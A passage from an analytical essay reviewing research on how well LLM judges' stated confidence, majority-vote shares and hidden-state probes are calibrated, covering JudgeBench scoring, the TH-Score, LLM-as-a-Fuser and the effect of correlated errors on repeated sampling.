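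Some of the judges that were better calibrated with votes improved because their verdicts were more accurate, not because their confidence was lower. DeepSeek-R1's majority verdict was right on 85.43% of the pairs, compared with 76.86% for its single run. Its average confidence also rose, from about 89% to 93%, but its accuracy rose more. Gemini 2.5 Flash's ECE halved with votes, and nearly all of that improvement came from a 13-point gain in accuracy. R1-Distill-Qwen improved mostly through lower confidence, which fell by about seven points on average while its accuracy rose by only two.

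Votes worked well mostly for judges that reason at length before they reply. This is clearer in the Brier score, which takes discrimination into account. Votes have the lower Brier score for seven of the 14 judges, five of which are reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, o3-mini and the two R1-Distill models (smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning). The other two are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral-Nemo. Stated confidence has the lower score for the remaining seven judges.

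A plausible explanation is that each new run of a reasoning model follows a new line of reasoning, which can end in a different verdict. The other judges write their verdict straight away, so ten runs mainly estimate one token probability. The table fits this explanation, since the ECE of the votes is within half a point of the ECE of the token probability for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, and the two differ by less than five points for every judge with both figures.

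### How answer order can look like overconfidence

A judge that guessed blindly between two answers should be right about half the time. Mistral-Nemo was right on 20.29% of the pairs (71 of 350), far too few to be bad luck. The figure is hard to believe at face value, because it would mean that Mistral-Nemo can recognise the correct answer and then picks the other one. Reversing its verdicts would give 80% accuracy, better than any of the fourteen judges achieved in a single run.

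The likely explanation is JudgeBench's scoring rule. Tan and colleagues show the judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. They count the pair as right if the judge picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. They count the pair as wrong if the judge picks a different answer after the swap, on the grounds that it is guessing or can't reliably tell the answers apart.

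Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 0%. One that flips a coin each time scores 25% on average, because it must pick the better answer in both orders. A guessing judge averages 50% only if it guesses once per pair and keeps that guess when the order is swapped. Tan and colleagues therefore understate GPT-4o's performance when they describe its 50.86% with a plain prompt as no better than random guessing.

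Tian and colleagues do not say whether they showed the pairs in both orders, but judging by their scores, they very likely did. Their GPT-4o was right on 49.71% of the pairs, four pairs fewer than GPT-4o got right under the two-order rule with the plain prompt. Llama 3.3 70B scored 42.00% in their test, while a separate test that reported raw accuracy on the same benchmark found 66.4%. Scores well below 50% are also common under the two-order rule. Tan and colleagues measured 33.14% for Claude 3 Haiku and 13.14% for PandaLM, a small model trained specifically to judge.

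If the two-order rule was applied, it inflated the measured overconfidence. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It picks the correct answer both times on 40 pairs, the wrong answer both times on 10, and each answer once on the remaining 50. Out of 200 verdicts, 80 + 50 = 130 are right, or 65%. If the judge states 65% confidence every time, its average confidence equals the accuracy of its verdicts. But the two-order rule counts only the 40 pairs it got right both times as correct, which gives an accuracy of 40% and an ECE of 25 points.

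The mismatch arises because the judge states its confidence in a single verdict, after seeing the responses in one order, while the benchmark scores whether it is right in both orders. Being right in both is harder, and the prompt doesn't tell the judge that it will be scored this way.

The rule would explain the most overconfidence if every pair counted as wrong were really a reversal. Half of the verdicts on those pairs would then be right, so the accuracy of single verdicts would be halfway between the reported score and 100%. The table compares this upper limit on accuracy with average stated confidence, again assuming overconfidence in every bin.

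| Judge | Reported accuracy | Highest possible accuracy of single verdicts | Average stated confidence | Overconfidence that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 88.4% | 88.9% | 0.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 82.1% | 82.3% | 0.1 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 81.6% | 89.5% | 8.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 74.9% | 89.0% | 14.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.0% | 71.0% | 89.4% | 18.4 points |
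| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 60.1% | 94.5% | 34.4 points |

For DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, the scoring rule could account for practically all of the average overconfidence. For GPT-4o and the weaker judges it couldn't, even in this extreme case. Judges surely get some pairs wrong in both orders, so the rule probably explains some of the overconfidence, but less than in the extreme case. If Llama's single verdicts were right 66.4% of the time, as in the separate test, it was overconfident by about 23 points, half of its reported ECE. This is a rough estimate because the prompts in the two tests differed.

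The rule is less of a problem for the comparison between stated confidence and votes. Claude's average vote share of 99% is about 17 points above the highest accuracy its single verdicts could have had, while its stated confidence might match its accuracy on average. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, both measures are above the highest possible accuracy, but vote share is further above it.

Answer order also helps explain why the vote shares are so high. *Judging the Judges* (2024), which covers twelve judges and more than 100,000 comparisons, reports that the position bias of capable judges is more than random variation. If all ten runs use the same order, this bias can produce a unanimous vote that would reverse if the answers were swapped. Splitting the ten runs between the two orders would reveal the disagreement, but the near-unanimous votes suggest that Tian and colleagues did not mix orders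 within a set of ten.

Stated confidence could also be averaged over both answer orders. Suppose a judge prefers answer X with 90% confidence, and after the swap prefers answer Y, also with 90%. The implied probabilities that X is better are 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5. This is a sensibly low confidence when the order decides the verdict, and computing it takes two runs instead of ten. Tian and colleagues do not report trying this, nor do they explain how they would assign one confidence to two opposite verdicts.

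### A score written before the explanation

The prompt for stated confidence tells the judge to give the verdict and the score before the explanation, so a judge without hidden reasoning produces both before writing any analysis.

This arrangement probably lowers accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with a plain prompt that asks only for the preferred answer, and with one that has the judge write its own solution and analyse both answers before deciding. The second prompt raised accuracy from 50.86% to 56.57% overall, and from 66.07% to 75.00% on mathematics. They did not collect confidence scores, so the effect on calibration is unknown. In Li and colleagues' experiment on preference pairs, stating confidence after reasoning slightly reduced the error for both judges.

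The study comes closest to testing the effect of reasoning when it compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. R1 was 27 points more accurate in a single run, and its ECE was 12.07, compared with 36.21 for V3. Average stated confidence was nearly the same, at about 86% for V3 and 89% for R1. Reasoning seems to have raised accuracy to roughly the level of confidence that V3 was already stating. The two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not account for the entire gain.

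The results for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and other judges that answer directly therefore come from one rather unfavourable prompt. Putting the explanation before the verdict would be easy, and it would also affect the votes, since the voting prompt puts the verdict first as well.

### Discrimination and the TH-Score

Tian and colleagues report accuracy and six calibration measures, but not AUROC or any other direct measure of discrimination.

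The Brier scores still give some indication of how well stated confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. If a judge's confidence carries no information about which verdicts are right, its Brier score is at least p(1 − p) + ECE², where p is its accuracy and ECE is written as a fraction. For Gemini 2.5 Flash this bound is 0.239 + 0.093 = 0.332, but its score with stated confidence was 0.26. Its confidence must therefore have been considerably lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones, even though its ECE was a poor 30.49. DeepSeek-R1 was also clearly below its bound, with 0.13 against 0.19. GPT-4o scored 0.40, almost exactly its bound, so these figures give no indication that its stated confidence could separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

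The study's own alternative to ECE is the TH-Score. It considers only verdicts with a confidence within ε of 100% or of 0%, with ε normally set to 10 points. These are the verdicts that a user would accept or discard without checking. The formula is

TH-Score = (exp(a − 0.5) − 1) × c,

where a is the accuracy of those verdicts and c is the percentage of all verdicts that they make up. The score is positive if more than half of them are right, and it grows with both accuracy and coverage.

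GPT-4.1's confidence fell in the two zones on 38% of the pairs, and 83.46% of those verdicts were right, so the formula gives (exp(0.3346) − 1) × 38 = 15.1. The paper reports 7.55, exactly half. Its other scores are also about half of what the formula gives, perhaps because Tian and colleagues averaged over the high and low zones when the low zone was empty. Halving every score does not change the ranking.

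A more serious problem is that some scores belong to different judges in different tables. The main results table gives Qwen3 a TH-Score of 17.52 and DeepSeek-R1 14.59, while the table that varies ε reverses them. The scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 1.57 and 2.46, are also swapped. GPT-4.1-mini has 3.29 in one table and 2.71 in the other, and 2.71 is Gemini 2.5 Flash's score in the first. These discrepancies make it unclear which judge has the best TH-Score.

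The TH-Score is also a weak test of discrimination. If GPT-4.1 had stated 95% confidence in every verdict, all of them would fall in the high zone with an accuracy of 63.14%, and its TH-Score on the printed scale would be 7.0. Its real score of 7.55 is hardly better, although its real confidence was much more useful. Of the 133 verdicts in the zones, 111 (83%) were right, compared with 110 (51%) of the other 217, so a user would gain a lot by accepting the first group and checking the second.

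Accuracy and coverage, the two components of the score, are more informative than the score itself. They show that confidence above 90% should be treated very differently depending on the judge. Llama 3.3 70B gave 43.14% of its verdicts with confidence above 90%, and 53.64% of those were right. That is better than its overall accuracy of 42.00%, but hardly high enough to accept the verdicts unchecked. Mistral-Nemo gave 88.86% of its verdicts with confidence above 90%, and 19.61% of those were right, slightly below its accuracy on all pairs.

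### LLM-as-a-Fuser

Tian and colleagues also propose a remedy called LLM-as-a-Fuser. Several judges each write a verdict, a confidence score and an explanation for the same pair of answers. Another model, the fuser, then receives the question, both answers and everything the judges wrote. Its prompt instructs it to note the scores but give more weight to the quality of the explanations. It then states its own verdict and confidence. Unlike an ordinary judge under the study's prompt, the fuser has read a good deal of analysis before it states its confidence.

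The table shows a selection of the twelve fusers alongside two baselines that combine the judges' verdicts by simple arithmetic. Majority voting takes the most common verdict. Entropy-weighted voting gives more weight to judges whose confidence is further from an even split.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Fuser's accuracy when judging alone | Its ECE when judging alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 80.00 | 10.77 | – | – |
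| Entropy-weighted voting | 81.71 | 8.48 | – | – |
| Fuser: Qwen3-235B | 86.29 | 6.42 | 77.43 | 11.78 |
| Fuser: o3-mini | 84.86 | 8.16 | 74.29 | 15.97 |
| Fuser: GPT-4.1-mini | 83.14 | 10.24 | 55.71 | 32.70 |
| Fuser: DeepSeek-R1 | 68.57 | 21.44 | 76.86 | 12.07 |
| Fuser: Mistral-Nemo | 67.43 | 20.49 | 20.29 | 74.22 |
| Fuser: GPT-4.1-nano | 57.71 | 37.25 | 26.86 | 57.03 |
| Fuser: GPT-4o | 49.71 | 44.07 | 49.71 | 39.25 |

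Qwen3 gave the best result, with 86.29% accuracy and an ECE of 6.42. It overruled the majority on 46 pairs and was right on 34 of them. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, even for the best of twelve fusers. Qwen3 must have used information in the explanations, or in the answers themselves, that a vote count leaves out.

Only four of the twelve fusers were more accurate than majority voting; one matched it and seven were less accurate. Only Qwen3 and o3-mini had a lower ECE than entropy-weighted voting, which needs no additional model. Tian and colleagues emphasise how much weak judges improve as fusers, above all Mistral-Nemo, which gained 47 points in accuracy and cut its ECE by 54 points. But as a fuser, Mistral-Nemo was given the verdicts of much better judges, and it would have scored 80.00% instead of 67.43% if it had copied the majority.

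GPT-4o was the worst fuser. It overruled the majority wrongly on 112 pairs and correctly on 6, and ended with the same 49.71% accuracy it had alone. Its ECE rose from 39.25 to 44.07, so it seems to have become more confident after reading the other judges' explanations. DeepSeek-R1's failure is more surprising, because it was one of the best judges alone but did markedly worse as a fuser. A good judge is evidently not always a good fuser, and a user would need labelled pairs to find out which model to trust as one. A user who has labelled pairs could instead use them to correct a single judge's confidence, which might take less computation than running a panel and a fuser on every case.

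## Stated confidence, ten-sample votes and a hidden-state probe on four benchmarks

Tian and colleagues had their judges write a confidence score before any explanation, and they trained none of their confidence measures on labelled verdicts. In December 2025, Radharapu and five colleagues at Meta released *Calibrating LLM Judges*, a study of judges that instead reason at length before giving a verdict. The study also tests a linear probe, a very small model trained on labelled verdicts to predict from the judge's internal activations whether a verdict is right.

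### Eight judges and four sets of pairs

All eight judges are open models, because a probe needs access to the activations. Five are general models with a judging prompt: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 20B. The other three are J1 judges, which are versions of Llama 8B, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B that Meta fine-tuned to judge.

The prompt tells the judge to reason first, voicing any doubts, and then give a verdict and a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the answer is to be correct. The form of the verdict depends on the model family. Llama judges name the winner, Qwen judges score each reply from 0 to 10 and the higher-scoring reply wins, and GPT-OSS picks one of five options ranging from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better".

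The pairs come from four benchmarks:

- PPE Preference has 10,200 pairs of chatbot replies with the choices of human users.
- PPE Correctness has 12,700 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, from five test sets in mathematics, coding, science, general knowledge and instruction following.
- JudgeBench has 620 pairs here, because it includes the set built from Claude's answers.
- RewardBench has about 3,000 pairs, mostly chat and human preference, with some safety, coding and reasoning. It is the easiest of the four for most of the judges.

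Radharapu and colleagues probably scored each JudgeBench pair in one order only. Their weakest judges were right on 54.9% of the pairs, close to a coin flip, and Llama 70B was right on 64.4%, close to the raw accuracy that Norman and colleagues found for a Llama model of that size. These results therefore shouldn't be affected by the two-order rule that probably inflated overconfidence in the study by Tian and colleagues. The judges were still overconfident, and Llama 70B's stated confidence on JudgeBench had an ECE of 0.145.

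### The Kuiper statistic

The main measure in the study is the Kuiper statistic. To compute it, one sorts the n verdicts by confidence from lowest to highest and keeps a running total of how far the outcomes differ from the confidences. With S_j for the confidence of verdict j, R_j for its outcome (1 or 0) and W_j for a weight,

C_k = (1/n) Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (R_j − S_j) W_j,

starting from C₀ = 0. The Kuiper statistic is the highest value of C_k minus the lowest. A long run of overconfident verdicts pulls the total down and a run of underconfident ones pushes it up, so the statistic measures the worst accumulated error over any stretch of the confidence scale.

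The invented judge from the first section can illustrate the Kuiper statistic, with all weights set to 1. Of the first 40 verdicts, stated at 70%, 26 are right where 28 should be, so the running total falls to −0.02. Of the 60 verdicts at 90%, 45 are right where 54 should be, and the total falls to −0.11. The Kuiper statistic is 0.11, the same as the ECE. If 34 of the first 40 had been right, the total would rise to 0.06 and then fall to −0.03, giving a Kuiper statistic of 0.09 and an ECE of 0.15. The Kuiper statistic is therefore smaller than the ECE when a judge is underconfident at one level and overconfident at another.

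In return, it needs less data. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of measure in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*. According to *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025), they proved that ECE requires far more observations to detect the same miscalibration. Their definition assumes that no two scores are equal, but judges repeat the same few round numbers, so the example above treats each group of equal scores as a block.

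Radharapu and colleagues weight each gap by its stated confidence, so a gap at 90% counts 1.8 times as much as a gap at 50%. Their reason is that users keep the high-confidence verdicts and send the others elsewhere. With these weights, the first example gives 0.095. The printed formula should give values below ECE for a judge that is overconfident at every level, but many of the reported values are slightly above it. The researchers may have divided by the sum of the weights instead of n, which gives 0.116 in the example, or left the weights out. Neither would much affect comparisons between methods.

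### Stated confidence against ten votes

For two benchmarks, the table gives the Kuiper statistic of stated confidence, of the majority verdict's vote share in ten runs at temperature 0.7, and of the probe. Lower values are better.

| Judge | JudgeBench: stated | Votes | Probe | PPE Preference: stated | Votes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.205 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 0.173 | 0.150 | 0.062 |
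| J1 Llama 8B | 0.274 | 0.271 | 0.122 | 0.192 | 0.323 | 0.051 |
| Llama 70B | 0.152 | 0.238 | 0.062 | 0.123 | 0.234 | 0.040 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.156 | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.122 | 0.211 | 0.034 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.139 | 0.296 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.351 | 0.043 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.103 | 0.159 | 0.055 | 0.196 | 0.038 | 0.066 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.114 | 0.076 | 0.037 | 0.195 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.128 | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.227 | 0.206 | 0.146 |

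Stated confidence does better than votes for four of the eight judges on JudgeBench and four on PPE Preference, an even split on each. It does better for five judges on PPE Correctness and six on RewardBench. The result depends a lot on the judge: stated confidence is better on all four benchmarks for Llama 70B and Scout, but votes are better on all four for GPT-OSS.

The 4–4 split on JudgeBench slightly overstates how well the votes did. J1 Llama 8B's two figures are practically equal, and Llama 8B's large difference mostly disappears under ECE, which is 0.188 for stated confidence and 0.171 for votes. Llama 8B's vote shares seem to have been too low for some verdicts and too high for others, and these errors partly cancel in the Kuiper measure. Where stated confidence wins, it also wins clearly under ECE, for example by 0.145 to 0.224 for Llama 70B.

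The Llama judges' votes were overconfident because their runs agreed too much. Scout was right on 53% of the PPE Preference pairs, but if its votes were overconfident in every bin, about 86% of its runs gave the same verdict on average. So even when a judge reasons first, its runs can mostly agree while its accuracy is close to chance.

Radharapu and colleagues report that the Qwen judges' votes are instead underconfident, and they attribute this to the model family. The verdict format could also be the cause, since only the Qwen judges score the replies separately. On the mathematics pairs of PPE Correctness, Qwen 32B was right 95.6% of the time when it also stated a confidence, but its vote shares had an ECE of 0.290. If the votes were underconfident, the average share must have been roughly 70%. Ten runs that each choose the right reply 95% of the time would agree far more often than that.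 Either the sampled runs were much less accurate, or many of them ended without a winner, perhaps because both replies got the same score or the judge never finished its reasoning. Radharapu and colleagues do not explain how they counted such runs, so I would not conclude much from Qwen's low agreement.

Judging 10,000 pairs by ten-sample vote takes 100,000 full reasoning traces, whereas using stated scores takes 10,000, each a few tokens longer. The researchers tried 5 to 30 runs and temperatures from 0 to 1.5, and found that most models had the lowest errors with ten runs at a temperature of 0.7. Adding more runs hardly helped and tended to make the judges more overconfident.

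They also tuned the confidence prompt. With a 0–100 scale, inviting the judge to voice doubts in its reasoning reduced the Kuiper statistic from 0.178 to 0.145 for Llama 70B and from 0.203 to 0.143 for Llama 8B. J1 Llama 70B also improved, but J1 Llama 8B got slightly worse, from 0.171 to 0.185. The prompts that invited doubt also asked how likely the answer was to be correct, while the others asked how confident the judge was, so the improvement could come from either change.

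### Why easy pairs make a judge look calibrated

On RewardBench, stated confidence has a lower Kuiper statistic than the probe for seven of the eight judges, and a lower ECE for all eight. J1 Llama 8B's stated confidence has an almost perfect Kuiper statistic of 0.009 on RewardBench, but its 0.274 on JudgeBench is the worst of any judge's stated confidence there.

J1 Llama 8B states a confidence in the low eighties more or less regardless of the benchmark. That is close to its accuracy on RewardBench, so its better calibration there doesn't mean it became much better at assessing itself. It was right on 54.9% of the JudgeBench pairs and 84.4% of the RewardBench pairs. Average confidence can differ from accuracy by no more than the ECE, so its average confidence was at most 81% on JudgeBench and about 84% or 85% on RewardBench. If it was overconfident throughout JudgeBench, its accuracy rose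 by nearly 30 points between the two benchmarks and its confidence by only three or four.

Radharapu and colleagues give the same explanation for RewardBench in general, that high accuracy makes overconfidence look like good calibration. The table shows the extent of this effect in their figures for Qwen 32B. It lists the model's ECE on every test set, ordered from the set where the model is least accurate to the one where it is most accurate, with PPE Correctness split into its five parts.

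| Test set | Qwen 32B's accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, votes | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Preference | 67.2% | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| MBPP-Plus (coding) | 67.3% | 0.233 | 0.037 | 0.038 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 68.4% | 0.173 | 0.090 | 0.065 |
| GPQA (science) | 72.3% | 0.137 | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| JudgeBench | 79.7% | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 84.9% | 0.048 | 0.199 | 0.028 |
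| RewardBench | 93.8% | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 95.6% | 0.036 | 0.290 | 0.032 |

The error of stated confidence mostly shrinks as accuracy rises. If Qwen was overconfident in every bin, its stated confidence averaged between 86% and 91% on the first six sets, although its accuracy on them ranged from 67% to 85%. The error of vote shares mostly grows as accuracy rises, except on RewardBench. The shares seem to have stayed between about 60% and 70%, which is about right for a set where the judge is correct 67% of the time but far too low for mathematics.

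For Qwen 32B on PPE Preference, the votes had a lower calibration error than stated confidence (0.038 against 0.196), but they benefited from the same sort of coincidence as J1 Llama 8B's stated confidence did on RewardBench. A calibration error from a single benchmark may reflect the benchmark's difficulty more than the judge. To find out whether a judge's 85% can be trusted, users need pairs about as difficult as their own, or several sets that differ in difficulty.

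### How the probe works

As a judge processes text, each layer of the network updates a long list of numbers for every token. These are the hidden activations, or residual stream. The probe takes the list h for the last token of the judge's output at one layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds everything up:

p = w · h + b, cut off at 0 and 1.

The result p is the estimated probability that the verdict is right. Radharapu and colleagues fitted w and b by running each judge on 4,000 labelled pairs, half from PPE Preference and half from PPE Correctness, and minimising the Brier score of p against whether the verdict was right. Fitting the probe doesn't change the judge. Every judge needs its own probe, and may need a new one after further fine-tuning. Middle layers worked best, such as layer 16 in the 8B and 32B models and layer 32 in the 70B models.

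On JudgeBench, which was not used in training, the probe had the lowest Kuiper statistic for all eight judges. It did poorly on RewardBench, with a Kuiper statistic of 0.166 for J1 Llama 8B. Radharapu and colleagues describe the probe as conservative by design and suggest that this is desirable in medicine, law and finance.

I think the probe was underconfident on RewardBench because its training pairs were harder, not because it was trained to be cautious. The Brier score rewards the true probability, so nothing in the training favours low numbers. J1 Llama 8B was right on about 60% of the kinds of pairs the probe learned from and on 84% of RewardBench. If the probe was underconfident throughout RewardBench, its average confidence there was about 65%, not much above the 60% accuracy on the kinds of pairs it was trained on. For the same reason, it would be overconfident on a benchmark harder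 than the training pairs.

A comparison of training losses supports the same conclusion. On RewardBench, a probe trained on Llama 70B with cross-entropy, another proper scoring rule, had a Kuiper statistic of 0.037, against 0.117 with the Brier score. On JudgeBench, the cross-entropy probe was much worse, at 0.190 against 0.055. Another loss did reasonably well on all four benchmarks for Llama 70B but not for the other two judges in the comparison. The Brier-trained probe's RewardBench figure for Llama 70B is 0.117 here but 0.065 in the main results, so these numbers depend more on training details than the near-zero variation reported between data splits suggests.

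### Whether the probe finds hidden information or just uses its labels

The probe was trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts, while stated confidence and votes used no labels, so it is hard to tell why the probe did better. It might use information in the activations that the judge's stated score leaves out. Or it might only have learned from the labels how often the judge is right, and knowing that would also correct most of the overconfidence in a stated score.

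Radharapu and colleagues did not include the obvious control, which is to fit a recalibration map to the stated scores using the same 4,000 labels. They applied temperature scaling to token probabilities, but only in a comparison of AUROC, which does not measure calibration.

The reported accuracy figures allow a rough comparison between the probe and a constant confidence. Llama 70B was right on about 66% of the pairs in the two training benchmarks, counting the five parts of PPE Correctness as equally large, and on 64% of JudgeBench. Assigning 66% confidence to every JudgeBench verdict would give an ECE of between 0.01 and 0.02, compared with the probe's 0.077. By the same calculation, a constant has a lower ECE than the probe for six of the eight judges, all except the two Qwen models. The constant has a slight advantage because it fills only one bin, so small samples inflate its ECE less.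 But it can't separate correct verdicts from errors, so a low ECE alone doesn't show that the probe has found a useful signal in the activations.

AUROC is a better test of that, and the study reports it for seven judges on JudgeBench.

| Judge | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.468 | 0.524 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.535 | 0.554 |
| Llama 70B | 0.580 | 0.581 |
| J1 Llama 70B | 0.620 | 0.632 |
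| Qwen 32B | 0.692 | 0.712 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.689 | 0.691 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.645 | 0.620 |

The probe has the higher AUROC for six of the seven judges, and the average difference across all seven is about 0.01 in its favor. With 620 pairs, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so most of these differences could be due to chance. The largest gain is for Llama 8B, but the probe's AUROC there is still close to 0.5, so it barely separates right verdicts from wrong ones, even though it reduced the Kuiper statistic from 0.205 to 0.072.

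Radharapu and colleagues also show that the verdicts the probe rates with high confidence are more accurate than those the judge rates with high confidence. But the probe gives high confidence to fewer verdicts, and a stricter selection should be more accurate. Because the AUROCs are so close, the two methods would probably have similar accuracy if a user raised the threshold on the stated score until both kept the same number of verdicts.

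The evidence for hidden information is stronger on the PPE sets. The probe's ECE for Qwen 32B was between 0.028 and 0.067 on all five parts of PPE Correctness, where accuracy ranged from 67% to 96%. A constant confidence of about 72% would be off by more than 20 points on mathematics. A map fitted to the stated scores might not be this well calibrated either, because Qwen's average score was about as high on coding as on general knowledge. The probe must have used something else in the activations. This could simply be the subject, since activations surely differ between coding and mathematics questions, and the probe would learn from the labels that this judge is good at mathematics. A user could get much of the same benefit by fitting a separate map for each kind of task.

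Some of the information the probe uses may also be in the text of the judge's reasoning. The judge writes its reasoning, including its doubts, before the probe reads the activations, and Radharapu and colleagues intended the probe to use those doubts. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the same labels but given only the reasoning text would show how much the activations add.

Two later studies of judges give better evidence that activations hold usable information, though neither is about stated confidence. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained linear probes on activations from before the verdict to predict whether a judge would change its choice when the two replies swapped places. The probes beat a combined baseline on JudgeBench for the four judges tested and also worked on MT-Bench without retraining. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used probes to predict which reply was better,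 and they were more accurate than the judges' own verdicts on all eight benchmarks, by 12 points on average. In one comparison, a probe on an unmodified judge also beat a 24-billion-parameter judge fully fine-tuned on the same labels, so the labels alone can't explain that result. The labels were still needed, because on adversarial pairs an untrained reading of the activations was wrong at every layer.

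### How a model arrives at the number it states

If the activations hold information that the stated score lacks, that information must be lost when the model produces the score. Two studies from March 2026 looked at how models compute stated confidence. Both used models that answer questions, so their findings may not apply to judges.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, asked whether a model works out its confidence only when the prompt requests it, or forms an assessment as soon as the answer is there and retrieves it later. They gave Gemma 3 27B a question and its own earlier answer, then a line break, then a request for confidence that ended in a colon. A token can draw only on the tokens before it, so any confidence stored at the line break must have formed without the request.

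Several interventions suggest that confidence is indeed stored at the line break:

- The researchers computed the average difference between activations on high- and low-confidence answers and added it at the line break. This raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62, while the same change at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break it did nothing.
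- They replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average, which drove confidence down to the lowest category. Restoring the original activation at the line break alone, in layer 25, recovered 24% of the loss.
- They moved the line-break activation from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same.
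- With a very short prompt, they stopped the final colon from drawing on the line break, and the first token of the stated confidence changed in up to 21% of cases. Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

The stored assessment also contained information that the token probabilities did not. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. In this model, stated confidence and token-probability confidence therefore measure rather different things, which fits the gaps between them in the experiments on judges.

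The experiments show that Gemma's confidence forms before the request for it, but they are less conclusive about whether it forms while Gemma is writing the answer. In the experiments, Gemma read an answer it had given earlier, after an opening line that identified the answer as its own. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the activations would be the same during writing because they depend only on the preceding text. But the preceding text was different when Gemma originally wrote the answers, because the confidence instructions came before them.

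In the main experiments, Gemma 3 27B answered trivia, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B answered trivia. Neither model reasoned before stating its confidence. The researchers also tested one reasoning model, Magistral Small 24B, on trivia. It is more similar than Gemma to a judge that reasons before stating its confidence. Erasing the activation at the line break had no effect in Magistral, probably because information about confidence was spread over the reasoning and was strongest at its end.

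Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked whether stated confidence and actual accuracy share an internal representation. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Deleting ten directions that predict accuracy left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its predictive power.

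Miao and Ungar conclude that a model's activations contain information about when it is likely to be wrong, but its stated confidence doesn't reflect this. To correct the stated confidence, they estimated accuracy with the first probe and adjusted the activations until the stated confidence matched the estimate. On mathematics questions this reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. As before, the probe had labels that the unmodified score lacked, and they did not compare the results with a recalibrated score.

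They also report that the two directions become opposed, with a cosine similarity of −0.63, when a prompt asks for both an answer and a confidence. They call this "reasoning contamination" and advise separating the two tasks. But the experiment doesn't show that reasoning has this effect, so it isn't evidence of a problem for judges that reason and state a confidence in one reply. The prompt asked for the confidence before the solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason or write anything.

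What the models were rating may partly explain the difference between the two studies. Miao and Ungar's models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, predicted whether they could solve a problem they hadn't attempted. Gemma rated an existing answer, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well (AUROC 0.71). Judges normally state confidence in a verdict they have already reached, which is closer to Gemma's task.

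On JudgeBench, the probes were little better than the stated scores at detecting judges' errors. This suggests that the judges' hidden states don't contain much accurate information about those errors beyond what the scores reflect. But the probes were simple and trained on other benchmarks, so a better one might find more. For now, most of the evidence that judges have much more information about their errors than they state comes from small models predicting whether they will answer questions correctly.

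## Repeated samples that agree on a wrong answer

On JudgeBench, several judges gave almost the same verdict in all ten runs, even on pairs they got wrong. A stable bias alone can cause this agreement.

### A judge that prefers longer replies

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of replies. The longer reply is better in 60 pairs and the shorter one in 40. The judge ignores quality, and each run picks the longer reply with 90% probability. A single run is right 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time.

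With many runs per pair, the majority almost always picks the longer reply. Accuracy rises from 90% to 100% on the 60 pairs where the longer reply is better and drops from 10% to 0% on the other 40, so overall accuracy rises only from 58% to 60%. The vote share for the longer reply approaches 90% on every pair. Ten runs estimate that share to within about 9 points and a hundred runs to within about 3, but it measures only how strongly the judge favours length. Used as a confidence, the 90% vote share is 30 points too high and has an AUROC of 0.5.

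More votes would help a lot if the errors were independent. A judge that was right in 58% of its runs on every single pair would reach about 95% accuracy with the majority of 101 runs. What separates the two judges is the intraclass correlation ρ, which here means the correlation between one run being right and another run on the same pair being right. N runs are worth

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

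independent runs, and this can't exceed 1/ρ however large N gets. In the example ρ is 0.63, so ten runs are worth 1.5 independent ones, and no number of runs is worth more than 1.6.

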